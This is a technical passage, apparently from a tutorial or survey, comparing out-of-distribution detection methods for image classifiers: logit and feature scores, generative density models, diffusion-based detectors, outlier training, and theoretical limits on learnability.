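In the table, h stands for an image's features, z for its logits and p for its class probabilities. A higher score means the image looks more like the training data.

| Score | Formula | Needed besides the network and the image | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | maxₖ pₖ | nothing | How clearly does one label win? |
| ODIN | confidence after dividing the logits by T and adjusting the image | usually unfamiliar images, for tuning | How far is the top logit above the average? |
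| Energy | log Σₖ exp(zₖ) | nothing | How high are the logits overall? |
| Mahalanobis | −min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | average features μ_c of each class and their covariance Σ | How far are the features from the nearest class average? |
| Nearest neighbours | −(distance from h to the k-th nearest training features) | features of the training images | Are there similar training images? |
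| ViM | log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − α‖r‖ | main directions of the training features | How much of h lies outside those directions, given the logits? |
| Ensemble disagreement | average entropy of the networks' outputs − entropy of their average output | several trained networks | Do the networks agree? |

ODIN comes from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, usually 1,000. This lowers the confidence for the logits 4, 2 and 1 from 84.4% to 33.4%, barely above an even split. The useful effect is on the ranking of images. For a large T and K classes, the score is approximately

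1 / (K − (1/T) Σᵢ (z_max − zᵢ))

so it depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average one. Ordinary confidence depends mostly on the closest competitors. An image with the logits 6, 5 and −5 has a confidence of 73%, and its largest logit is 4 above the average. With the logits 3, 0 and 0, the confidence is 91% but the lead over the average is only 2. Confidence ranks the second image as more familiar, while the high-temperature score ranks the first higher. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that developers use a much milder temperature when they want to correct overconfident probabilities.

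ODIN also changes each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

where S is the confidence at temperature T. The score of a familiar image tends to rise more than that of an unfamiliar one, which widens the gap. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε by testing them on 8,925 scene photographs that served as unfamiliar data, so ODIN's settings depend on more than the classifier and its training images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes the search for ε so that it needs no unfamiliar images.

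Energy and confidence are closely related, because the logarithm of the confidence is z_max − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For the logits 4, 2 and 1, this is 4 − 4.17, or −0.17. Liu and colleagues argue that the subtraction discards useful information, because both terms tend to be higher for familiar images. Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, but it is also affected when a class's logit is consistently high or low across all images. If a network tends to give 8 a high logit, an 8 can look more familiar than an equally clear 1. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

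The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. ViM also uses deviations in these directions. It removes the part of an image's feature vector that lies along the directions containing most of the training variation, then measures the length r of the remainder. It treats αr, where α is a constant, as the logit of an extra class, so a larger r makes the image more likely to be flagged as out-of-distribution.

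Disagreement distinguishes uncertainty that the networks share from uncertainty that comes from differences between them. Suppose two networks classify a digit as 7 or 1. If both give each label a probability of 50%, as they might for an ambiguous digit, the average output and each individual output have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. If one network gives 7 a probability of 90% and the other gives 1 a probability of 90%, the average output still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual output has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits.

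### Three scores on four images

Suppose a network separates 7s from 1s with three features. The first is the logit for 7, the second is the logit for 1, and the third affects neither logit. The features average (4, 0, 0) for 7s and (0, 4, 0) for 1s. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 1 and 0.04.

| Image | Features | Confidence | Log-sum-exp | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
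|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | (4, 0, 0.1) | 98.2% | 4.02 | 0.25 |
| Sloppy 7 | (2.5, 1.5, 0) | 73.1% | 2.81 | 4.5 |
| Dog | (5, 1, 1) | 98.2% | 5.02 | 27 |
| Letter Z | (3.8, 0.2, 0) | 97.3% | 3.83 | 0.08 |

Confidence cannot separate the dog from the clear 7, and energy ranks the dog as the most familiar of the four images. The Mahalanobis distance can reject the dog because its third feature is five standard deviations from its usual value and contributes 25 of the 27 points. None of the three scores can reject the letter Z without also rejecting the sloppy 7, because the Z's features are almost the same as a typical 7's.

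### When the features overlap

Li and colleagues argue that such failures are inherent in this kind of detection. Feature-based scores measure whether an image's features are unusual, and logit-based scores measure whether its label is uncertain, but neither measures whether the image came from a different distribution.

An experiment with an 18-layer ResNet demonstrates the problem with features. The network was trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and classified these with 95% accuracy. When it was tested on dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. To recognise cats, the network only had to separate them from vehicles, and features that do so are likely to respond to dogs too.

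For larger networks, Li and colleagues estimated the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate them. They trained it on examples of both and tested it on new examples. The features came from two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from Textures, the plant and animal photographs in iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet-21K photographs of classes outside the training set. If the oracle's AUROC is below 100%, they call the difference irreducible error, meaning that no feature-based score could avoid it.

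This interpretation is too strong. If unfamiliar features formed a ring around the familiar ones, a linear classifier could not separate the two groups, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. Li and colleagues also describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible score, which is more accurate. The oracle still has an advantage over ordinary detectors because it learns from the unfamiliar data, so a poor result for it is good evidence that detection will be difficult.

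A second source of error is that the features may contain many irrelevant dimensions alongside the necessary information. Li and colleagues pooled the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, found the directions in which they varied most, and kept between 32 and 256 of these, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. A developer could not normally do this, because finding the best directions requires the unfamiliar data. In one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist.

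The overlap shrinks only slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks and found that even the largest version of DINOv2, the network used in the domain filter, had more than 5% oracle error on ImageNet-OOD. For every network, the best of six standard scores did worse than the oracle. In a separate comparison of 54 networks, detection improved sharply for some that had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-OOD comes from the same collection, so these networks may already have learned the classes that were meant to be unfamiliar.

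### When the label is uncertain

Logit-based scores fail when a familiar image has an uncertain label or an unfamiliar image has a clear one. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which lowers networks' confidence. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. On the striped images in Textures, the scores performed close to chance because the networks were about as confident as on familiar photographs.

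Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data and the same three unfamiliar sets. FPR@95 averaged 66.5% for confidence and above 60% for the largest logit, entropy and energy, so all four scores accepted most of the unfamiliar images.

They found similar problems with a text classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the unfamiliar data were sentence pairs based on image captions, the FPR@95 was at least 95% for all four scores. This is weaker evidence against the scores, because the same three labels apply to the new pairs (a covariate shift). Accepting the pairs may be correct if the classifier labels them well.

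Combining features and logits does not reliably solve the problem. When Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised confidence score, detection improved on Textures for some networks but did not clearly improve on the other two datasets. ViM did not consistently outperform confidence or the Mahalanobis distance. In the four-image example, the letter Z would still score as familiar under any combination of the three scores.

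### Disagreement and the amount of data

As a measure of unfamiliarity, disagreement between networks has the advantage of ignoring ambiguity on which the networks agree. But Li and colleagues object that it measures uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian method, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights, would settle on one set of weights. There would then be no disagreement about any image, including an unfamiliar one such as a dog.

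They showed this by training a Bayesian final layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using fixed features from an 18-layer ResNet. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached the result for a single final layer. The experiment did not test an ensemble of whole networks.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found the opposite trend for small training sets of MNIST digits. They compared an ordinary LeNet-5 with a Bayesian version from which they sampled 500 sets of weights. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for clothing, handwritten characters, Japanese characters and printed letters.

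| Score | 500 digits | 1,000 digits | 5,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit, ordinary network | 41.4 | 50.4 | 76.1 |
| Entropy, ordinary network | 46.8 | 73.3 | 79.4 |
| Nearest neighbours among the logits, ordinary network | 86.0 | 85.4 | 92.2 |
| Entropy of the average output, Bayesian network | 85.8 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Disagreement, Bayesian network | 86.7 | 90.4 | 95.3 |

Disagreement became more useful as the number of digits increased. This does not refute the argument about unlimited data, because 5,000 digits is less than a tenth of MNIST's training set. After training on 500 digits, the Bayesian network also classified more accurately than the ordinary one (92.6% against 84.2%). Disagreement added little, since the entropy of the average output worked about equally well. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a pretrained ResNet, disagreement did much worse than an ordinary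 network's entropy (68.7% against 90.5%). Raina and Schmah attribute this to the distribution of weights they assumed before training.

The argument about unlimited data also requires that familiar images determine all the weights that matter. Gray digits cannot do this for a three-channel network, because they contain no colour. However many gray digits the developers use, networks with different random starting weights could still produce different outputs for a red 7 or a colour photograph of a dog, unless weight decay had removed the initial differences. Li and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this variation in outputs, because it used the same features with every set of final-layer weights.

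### Which score works best

A score that measures something other than unfamiliarity can still be useful if the two are usually correlated, as they are on many benchmarks. For a DenseNet (a convolutional network with many connections between layers) trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that ODIN reduced the FPR@95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs from 34.7% to 4.3%. ODIN was less effective for CIFAR-100, where the FPR@95 on resized Tiny ImageNet photographs fell only from 82.2% to 57.0%. On Gaussian noise, the FPR@95 stayed at 100% and the AUROC rose from 31% to 41%, so ODIN still tended to rank noise as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 photographs.

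Most of these scores also take little computation. Confidence and energy need almost none beyond the classifier's normal output. ODIN also computes a gradient and runs the network again, while the Mahalanobis distance requires only the class averages and one matrix. Nearest neighbours can require storing a feature vector for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Methods that use several sets of weights take more computation. In Raina and Schmah's tests, the Bayesian methods took 0.03 to 0.12 seconds, and the others took 0.002 to 0.03 seconds.

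No score is best in every setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They used a 13-layer convolutional network trained from scratch with three methods, and a pretrained vision transformer that they trained further. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the training data, measured in the features of another network, CLIP. The table shows which scores did best.

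| Test | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified familiar images | Confidence and other probability scores | Confidence and other probability scores |
| Near unfamiliar images | Energy and the largest logit | No single kind |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD and energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD and NNGuide | Several scores, including ViM |

CTM compares the direction of an image's features with that of the class averages, fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide combines energy with similarity to training images. Reconstruction error, like ViM's remainder, measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the usual directions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the difference between the convolutional networks and the transformers to neural collapse, the tendency of features to cluster tightly around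 their class average and of these averages to line up with the final layer's weights. The convolutional networks were much closer to this state, which may explain why class averages and boundaries were more useful for them.

They also tried to predict from measures of neural collapse which scores would work for a new network. Their method gave a shortlist of about eight scores for each of a set of 18-layer ResNets. They then measured how far the best score on each shortlist fell short of the best of all 22. For far images, the average shortfall was 0.50, compared with 2.57 when the strongest single score was used for every network. Part of this gain came from counting only the best of several scores, since a random shortlist of the same size had a shortfall of 1.43. A developer with no unfamiliar images to test on would still have to choose one score from the list. For ImageNet networks and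 transformers, the method did no better than random shortlists.

A score's ranking can also depend on how a developer prepares the features. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons for the convolutional networks, though it rarely matched the leading scores. On ImageNet, the scaled version was the best score in 34% of comparisons, compared with 6% for the original. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe an earlier test of 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, in which no score was best for every recipe.

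### Judging familiarity from the weights alone

Several of these scores require training data, which developers often do not have when they download a finished network. *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a score that uses only the model and the image. The method changes the image slightly and compares a hidden layer's activations before and after, using cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. A large drop in similarity counts as a sign that the image is familiar.

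The author reasons that a network uses more of its representation for the kinds of image it was tuned for and compresses other kinds. A small change to a familiar image should therefore alter the activations more than the same change to an unfamiliar one. The author used the third-to-last convolutional layer and claimed that the method also works on other parts of a network.

One commenter objected that a network may be much more sensitive to small changes in some familiar inputs than in others. A digit network, for example, might react strongly to a small change in a 4 that resembles a 9 and hardly at all to the same change in a clear 0. The commenter also questioned the evidence, which was four images whose scores differed only modestly. The supposedly unfamiliar images were photographs that someone had scribbled on. They may still have shown recognisable objects, so they test for covariate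 shift rather than new classes.

Other commenters pointed to existing research and suggested training an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, and measuring its error on new images. The author replied that the published methods they had listed either needed a dataset or relied on classifiers being less confident about unfamiliar inputs. An autoencoder would need the training images too. But in practice the proposed score also needs some familiar images, to choose a threshold that accepts 95% of them.

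Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) also report evidence for the opposite pattern in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*. They measure how strongly small changes in one layer's activations affect the next layer. Their score, BLOOD, sums the squared rates of change over every pair of activations, one from each layer. Computing every rate would be slow, so they estimate the sum from 50 pairs of random vectors.

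Jelenić and colleagues tested BLOOD on two language models trained for eight text-classification tasks. Familiar texts tended to produce smaller changes between layers than unfamiliar ones, and BLOOD outperformed other scores that needed only the model. They found that training mainly smooths the network's response to familiar inputs, although on harder tasks it can also sharpen the response to unfamiliar ones.

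A strong response to small changes counts as a sign of familiarity in the LessWrong score but of unfamiliarity in BLOOD. The two methods are not directly comparable, because BLOOD measures changes in length as well as direction, and Jelenić and colleagues tested it on text rather than images. A developer would need images already known to be familiar or unfamiliar to find out which interpretation holds for a particular network.

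## Adding information about the inputs

A program can detect colour without a neural network. Before any conversion to gray, it compares the red, green and blue values of each pixel and rejects the image if they differ by more than a rounding error. This test accepts every gray digit and rejects both the red 7 and a colour photograph of a dog.

A simple density model can do the same. Suppose a developer fits a normal distribution to the pixels of the training images, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gray pixels have no chroma, so the estimated standard deviation in both chroma directions is zero. The developer has to set a minimum, such as 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. A shift of size d in a direction with standard deviation σ lowers the log density by d²/(2σ²). For a shift of 0.2 in one chroma direction, the loss is

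0.2² / (2 × (1/255)²) ≈ 1,300 nats

where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. A single faintly coloured pixel therefore makes an image about 10⁵⁶⁵ times less probable. The colour was in the input all along, and only the classifier ignored it.

Neither method can reject a gray photograph of a dog, because that requires a model of which gray images look like digits. One approach is to train a generative network to estimate p(x) for whole images and reject any image with a low density.

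### Density models that prefer unfamiliar images

Nalisnick and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know?*, tested this approach with three kinds of network. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. A flow is an invertible network that turns an image x into a vector z with a simple distribution, usually a standard normal, so that

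log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The last term, the volume term, corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around x.

The table shows their results for a flow called Glow, in bits per dimension. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more probable image.

| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images | One constant shade | Random pixels |
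|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) | 0.34 | 8.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) | 0.59 | 15.77 |

Both models assigned higher probability density to the unfamiliar dataset than to their own test images. The average gap between CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers was about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 pixel values, a factor of 2³³⁰⁰ in density. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so a few extreme images did not cause the gap. The PixelCNN and the autoencoder showed the same pattern, and averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing.

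The failure occurred in only one direction, as a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give better scores to CIFAR-10 photographs. This is mildly encouraging for a density model of digits, which are also plain images. But both models in the table gave their best scores to images of a single shade, so a digit model might readily accept a blank square.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute much of the effect to variance. Suppose a model has learned a standard normal distribution in each of 3,072 dimensions. Its own data have a variance of 1, so their log density averages 0.5 nats per dimension below the peak. Unfamiliar data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 average only 0.125 nats per dimension below it, so their total log density is 1,152 nats higher on average. Images of house numbers have nearly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs and a smaller variance, so in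 the paper's phrase they "sit inside" the photographs. If this is right, reducing an image's contrast should raise its likelihood, and moving all pixel values towards mid-gray did raise the likelihood of both datasets.

The derivation is a rough local approximation, and it applies in full only to flows whose volume term is the same for every image. The researchers trained such a flow, and it still assigned higher likelihood to the house-number images.

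Variance also explains why the pixel model recognises coloured images as unfamiliar, since they vary in chroma and the training digits do not. The model fails when unfamiliar images vary less than the training data.

### Typicality, complexity and estimation error

Researchers disagree about whether these densities are wrong. Some think they may be right, because the point of highest density in a high-dimensional distribution can be unlike any sample from it. For example, a standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but there is so little volume near the centre that nearly all samples lie about 28 units away, where the density is e³⁹² times lower. This observation led to typicality tests, which accept an image only if its log density is close to the training average, so they can reject an image of a house number because its density is too high.

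Another explanation is that the density mostly reflects how simple an image is. In a smooth image, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, which fits the low figures for constant images and the high ones for random pixels. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites several papers that attribute the problem to low-level features, which are similar across datasets and outweigh the semantic content.

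Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue instead that the models estimate the density incorrectly. Nobody would expect the source of CIFAR-10 to produce an image of a house number, even in an unlimited sample. If the true density at such images is zero, any positive density a model assigns them is an estimation error.

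The error can be very small. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 100 unfamiliar ones that never occur. If a model moves 0.01% of its probability to the unfamiliar images, it will rank each of them above every familiar one. The usual checks on a generative model would not reveal this error, because the model would generate an unfamiliar image only once in 10,000 samples, and its average log-likelihood on familiar images would fall only from −13.8155 to −13.8156.

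Zhang and colleagues also object to defining familiarity as typicality. For long sequences of ones and zeros in which each entry has a 75% chance of being a one, the typical set contains sequences with about 75% ones. It excludes the sequence of all ones, even though that is the most probable sequence. Replacing a typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore do not justify excluding the all-ones sequence.

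They support the estimation-error explanation with an experiment on PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. When they added a training objective that lowered the likelihood of chosen unfamiliar images, the model still gave familiar images high likelihoods. Models without the fault therefore exist, but ordinary training does not produce them.

The explanations overlap. There are far fewer smooth images than textured ones, so a model that mistakenly assigns a little probability to smooth images gives each one a high density. Complexity may therefore determine which images get too high a density from estimation error. A typicality test can help under either explanation because it rejects images with unusually high densities, whether or not those densities are correct.

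### Density depends on how the image is stored

Even a perfect density model has a problem, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. If an invertible function f re-encodes the input, the density becomes

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

so it falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together. Suppose brightness v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a camera stores v² instead. The new density is 1/(2v). Pixels with brightness 0.1 and 0.9 were equally probable before, but now the darker one has nine times the density. The picture contains the same information in both encodings.

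Le Lan and Dinh prove that re-encoding the inputs can produce almost any ranking of them by density. One re-encoding gives every input the same density. In two or more dimensions, another can swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point without changing the overall distribution. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a density threshold relies on an unstated assumption that the chosen encoding suits the task.

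Zhang and colleagues reply that an input with zero density keeps zero density in any encoding, so re-encoding can't give an impossible image a higher density than a possible one. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real datasets are so cleanly separated, since even slight Gaussian noise gives every image some density. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the separation holds.

Dividing p(x) by the density of a background distribution avoids this problem, because re-encoding the inputs changes both densities by the same factor. The ratio is also a better measure of unfamiliarity than p(x) alone, because the probability that an image is unfamiliar depends on its density under both distributions.

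Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2 respectively. The exact density of familiar inputs ranks −3 as less familiar than 2, although −3 is far more likely to be familiar. As a detection score, this density has an AUROC of 85.5%, while the ratio of the familiar density to the unfamiliar one has an AUROC of 92.1%.

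A likelihood ratio between two models can cancel the advantage that simple images have. For example, a model trained on animal photographs might assign 3.5 bits per dimension to an animal photograph and 2.4 to an image of a house number, while a background model assigns 3.6 and 2.2. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the first model alone ranks the house number as more familiar. But the first model assigns the photograph 0.1 fewer bits per dimension than the background model does, and the house number 0.2 more, so the ratio correctly ranks the photograph as more familiar.

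Researchers have built the background model from perturbed copies of the training images, a general image compressor, or a large collection of varied pictures. Each choice is a guess about what unfamiliar images look like. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that likelihood ratios based on these models, and other fixes such as typicality tests, still reduce the model's likelihoods to one or a few numbers.

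### Diffusion models

Newer detectors often use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The basic training loss is an unreliable score for detecting unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues report that it failed badly when they tried it with a Diffusion Transformer. Most recent methods measure something else about the denoising process. DiffPath, for example, measures how quickly an image changes as it becomes noise and how sharply that path bends.

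Another method, LMD, damages an image, uses a diffusion model trained on familiar images to repair it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports uneven results for LMD. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it separates house numbers with an AUROC of 99.2%, on the same pair where Glow failed. Its AUROC is only 55.7% on celebrity faces and 60.4% on CIFAR-100. It also needs about 10,000 passes through the network per image.

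A Mahalanobis score on features from DINOv3, a network pretrained without labels, needs one pass and reaches 99.0%, 100% and 92.3% on the same three tests. As with the pretrained-feature filter, much of the information about the inputs comes from the other images used in pretraining.

CIFAR-100 is difficult to distinguish from CIFAR-10 because the photographs in both are similar and differ mainly in subject. *EigenScore* (2025) reports that likelihoods and path measurements often fail to separate the two datasets. Its score uses a covariance matrix derived from the diffusion model and improves the AUROC by up to 5% over the best earlier diffusion method.

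A model that fits familiar data better does not always detect unfamiliar data better. Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features for each class. They then deliberately made the fit worse by gradually replacing the measured covariance with a generic one, and detection improved at every step.

### Training with outliers

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that ranking images by their true density p(x) is the same as ranking them with an ideal classifier trained to separate familiar images from uniform noise. The noise has the same density everywhere, say 1, so the classifier's output is p(x)/(p(x) + λ), where λ is the ratio of noise images to familiar ones. This output rises with p(x). In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) similarly prove that density is the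 best possible score when unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. However, a digit classifier rarely needs to reject uniform noise, and learning to do so may not help it much in rejecting images of dogs.

A density ratio is equivalent to an ideal classifier that separates familiar images from the background set, so a developer can skip the density models and train a classifier directly on familiar images and outliers.

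Outlier exposure does this without adding a class. It trains the network to be uncertain about the outliers:

loss = average of −log p(y|x) over familiar images + α × average of −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x) over outliers

Here K is the number of classes and α sets the weight of the second term. With ten classes, an outlier's contribution to the loss before weighting is lowest, at 2.30, when the classifier gives every label 10%. If the classifier gives one label 99% and splits the rest equally among the others, the contribution is 6.12.

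The alternative is to add a "none of these" class and label every outlier with it. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* derives what each method would learn from unlimited data. Let r be the probability that an image is familiar rather than an outlier, and m the confidence of an ideal classifier that assumes the image is familiar. The extra class gets a probability of 1 − r, so one minus that probability is a direct measure of familiarity. After outlier exposure, the network's confidence is

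r × m + (1 − r)/K

which mixes familiarity with certainty about the label. The two scores can rank images differently:

| Image | r | m | Score from the extra class | Confidence after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy 4 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Letter Z | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The extra-class method ranks the sloppy 4 as more familiar than the letter Z, while outlier exposure ranks the Z as more familiar. In the paper's experiments, however, the methods performed similarly when trained in the same way.

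Using colour photographs as outliers can also train a three-channel network's response to colour, which gray digits do not train. But if all the outliers are in colour and all the digits are gray, the network can separate the two sets by colour alone. It could learn to reject anything coloured, including the red 7, and still accept a gray photograph of a dog. Including gray photographs among the outliers would remove this shortcut.

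### Low confidence far from the data

Outlier training does not cure the high confidence of ReLU networks far from the data, because the logits still grow linearly there. Rashid and colleagues propose a remedy called PreLoad, which gives the extra class a different kind of logit:

z_none = Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ² + b

The hᵢ are the features, and every weight wᵢ has to be positive. The extra logit grows with the squares of the features, while ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features themselves. Suppose there is a single feature h, the logit for 7 is 3h, and the extra logit is 0.1h² − 5. At h = 1, the two logits are 3 and −4.9, so the network predicts a 7. They are equal at about h = 31.6. At h = 40, they are 120 and 155, so the network gives the extra class nearly all the probability.

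Rashid and colleagues prove that with this logit, the confidence in an ordinary class can't approach 100% as an input moves outwards along a ray. They also prove that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network eventually predicts the extra class along almost every ray.

The methods used 300,000 random images as outliers during training. The table gives their FPR@95 in percent. The first four rows are averages over six unfamiliar datasets with ordinary pixel values, and the last two rows use noise with pixel values far outside the valid range.

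| Training data and test | Standard | Outlier exposure | Extra class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 70.6 | 31.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 60.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |
| MNIST, noise multiplied by 10,000 | 100 | 56.6 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, noise moved 10,000 units in a random direction | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 0 |

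Only PreLoad rejected both kinds of distant noise. For ordinary images, it had no clear advantage over a plain extra class. Its guarantee depends on large features, but an unfamiliar image with valid pixel values often produces small ones. The squared term is then small, so rejection depends on what the network learned from the outliers.

Rashid and colleagues fitted a density model, a mixture of normal distributions, to the standard network's features. It also handled distant noise well, rejecting all of it, but was worse at rejecting ordinary unfamiliar images. For MNIST, it accepted 47.7% of them, more than four times as many as plain confidence did.

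### What outlier training costs

Li and colleagues argue that an extra class for outliers works only when the training outliers resemble those that appear later. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but often missed hamsters and mice, whose names are closer in meaning to "keyboard" and "porcupine".

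This experiment used only two outlier classes, so it is a severe test. The 300,000 random images in Rashid and colleagues' experiment were far more varied. They reduced the FPR@95 for FashionMNIST from 70.6% to 2.2%, even though the unfamiliar sets were mostly digits, written characters and noise. Variety can therefore make up for a lack of close resemblance, but not always, as the CIFAR-100 figure of 27.5% shows.

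Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at recognising familiar objects in an unfamiliar form. Li and colleagues trained two 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, one with photographs from Tiny ImageNet as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on MNIST digits. But it also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images, and reduced it by more than 10 percentage points on covariate-shifted ones. The loss trains the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images, some of which may look like altered versions of the familiar classes. For the digit network, outliers that include coloured lettering could teach it to reject a red 7 it would otherwise have classified correctly.

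### What any detector can learn

No detector works against every source of unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues prove that for nearly any detection score, some unfamiliar distribution produces the same distribution of scores as the familiar one. Suppose the familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution in the plane and the score is their density, which depends only on distance from the centre. Moving every point onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre gives a distribution that looks completely different, but the score separates it from the familiar one no better than guessing.

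Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when an algorithm can learn, from familiar examples alone, to label familiar inputs correctly and reject inputs from new classes. Their article, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends a 2022 conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call the task learnable if, as the training set grows, a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best result its family of classifiers allows. The same guarantee must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

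If all pairs are allowed, the task is not learnable for any family of classifiers that can both accept and reject. The main obstacle is that in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs can overlap. Suppose some writers' letter O is identical to other writers' zero. Then no rule can avoid detection errors on both digits and letters, though accepting every image avoids them on digits and rejecting every image avoids them on letters. The best rule depends on how common the letters are, and the training digits contain no information about that.

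Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that the task remains unlearnable under three further conditions:

- for every possible input, the family contains a classifier that rejects it;
- there is no limit on how many different inputs a classifier in the family can accept;
- the family has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can divide in every possible way.

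Standard neural networks with continuous inputs usually meet all three conditions. This is surprising because a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable.

When familiar and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap, the task is learnable with fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but it helps little in practice because there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible gray images of just 28 by 28 pixels. For a single familiar class, the theorem also requires a family of rules that includes almost every possible rule. An algorithm could then succeed by accepting only images it has already seen, but it would need an impossibly large training set.

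Requiring one guarantee to hold across all distributions is also very strict. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish this from non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement that lets the amount of data needed depend on the distribution. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability.

Restricting the distributions can also make the task learnable. Fang and colleagues consider a bounded input space and a finite list of possible familiar distributions. The task is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, some classifier in the family is almost as good as possible on both the familiar data and all the unfamiliar distributions paired with it. Suppose the familiar images are gray digits and the unfamiliar ones are always colour photographs. A family containing a classifier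 that labels gray images and rejects coloured ones meets this condition, so the task is learnable. Some algorithm can therefore learn it, but the theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training on gray digits will.

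## What a transfer test can show

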